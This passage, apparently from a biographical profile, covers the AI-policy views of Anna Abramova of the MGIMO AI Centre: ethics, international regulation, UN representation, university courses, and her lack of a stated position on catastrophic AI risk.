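Abramova told the AI Journey conference on 23 November 2022 that ethics was becoming "a foundational value" around which the AI industry would develop, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's notice *Anna Abramova took part in the AI Journey conference*. The notice lists her as a member of the commission for the Russian AI Ethics Code, so she sat on it before the July 2024 election. She also introduced the centre's report on AI ethics debates, *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, at a round table, but the centre does not name her as an author.

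Abramova argued for human-centred AI products and discussed the relevance of the Russian code on the television programme *Agora* on 12 November, probably in 2022. The guests agreed that the code was among the best documents of its kind, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *The Director of the AI Center, A.V. Abramova, spoke about Artificial Intelligence*. Abramova was not a neutral judge of the code, since she was a member of the commission behind it.

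The section on diplomacy that Abramova co-wrote uses "human-centred" to mean that AI should improve people's lives and extend their abilities, and that machines should not simply replace them. In St Petersburg on 5 November 2025, she said that using AI effectively still depended on the human factor, including education, understanding and responsible use, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Speaks at the International Forum “IT-Dialogue 2025” in Saint Petersburg* (2025).

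### International rules and a fairer share for poorer countries

Abramova has consistently supported international cooperation on AI rules. According to the MGIMO AI Centre, she spoke about finding a balance in international regulation at the Russian Internet Governance Forum in April 2024, and in Vienna that December she discussed how global rules for AI and data could affect trade in goods and services. The Centre also reported that she emphasised the central role of UN bodies in coordinating national approaches when she addressed the Federation Council section in July 2025.

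At the Russian Internet Forum on 25 September 2025, Abramova focused on harmonised international approaches to regulating generative AI, according to the MGIMO AI Centre (2025). The other panellists included a foreign ministry official and the head of AI development at Yandex.

The reports of these talks are too brief to show what she wants to harmonise. Countries could agree fairly easily on technical standards or labels for AI-generated content, but agreeing on what chatbots may say about politics would be much harder. It is also unclear who she thinks should enforce common rules, a difficult question for a government that rejects supranational supervision.

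Abramova expects non-binding texts to have an effect. When *Governing AI for Humanity* came out in September 2024, she said its ideas would "inevitably be reflected" in international documents and national laws, according to the MGIMO AI Centre. UN member states soon took up its proposals for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, so she was right about the international level. The effect on national laws is harder to trace, because governments were already working on their own AI rules.

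Abramova made her clearest political statement at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. According to the MGIMO AI Centre, she welcomed the UN's efforts to spread the benefits of AI more fairly and hoped that its commitment to "technological equality among states" would also be reflected in "the representation of countries" on UN bodies that deal with AI. Her support for sharing the benefits continues the argument of her 2022 study of inequality, while her comment on representation suggests that she thought the existing balance of members could be fairer. She did not name an underrepresented country or propose a formula for seats. More seats might help poorer countries influence the rules, but would not by themselves give them computing power or data.

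### Universities

Abramova believes that universities should train AI specialists together with industry. On 26 September 2025, at the same internet forum in Russia, she joined a session on how IT companies and universities can build courses together, and presented the MGIMO master's programme as an example. She was promoting her own course, though, and the centre gave no figures on how its graduates have done. In St Petersburg that November, she called for an interdisciplinary approach to AI development.

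### Catastrophic risk

Abramova has no documented position on whether advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or escape human control. She has taken part in several discussions where the subject might have come up. On 20 June 2025, for example, she spoke about approaches to global regulation at a seminar of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that was preparing a study of AI safety, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Participates in Discussion on Global AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The centre reported no comment by her on extreme risks.

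The discussion questions at MGIMO's February 2024 seminar on the UN interim report included what should count as a red line for AI and how anyone could enforce it. The MGIMO AI Centre said these questions came from the report, so they do not show Abramova's own views. She also returned to *Agora* for a programme on brain implants, where the guests considered whether the technology might do more harm than good. The MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova participated in the discussion of AI* lists the questions but none of her answers.

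Her publications deal with dangers of AI other than loss of control. The section on diplomacy lists military uses of AI and the manipulation of public opinion as new threats, and the ethics index has no group of indicators for loss of control. She may consider that risk remote, or may have left it to others because her field is economics and trade.
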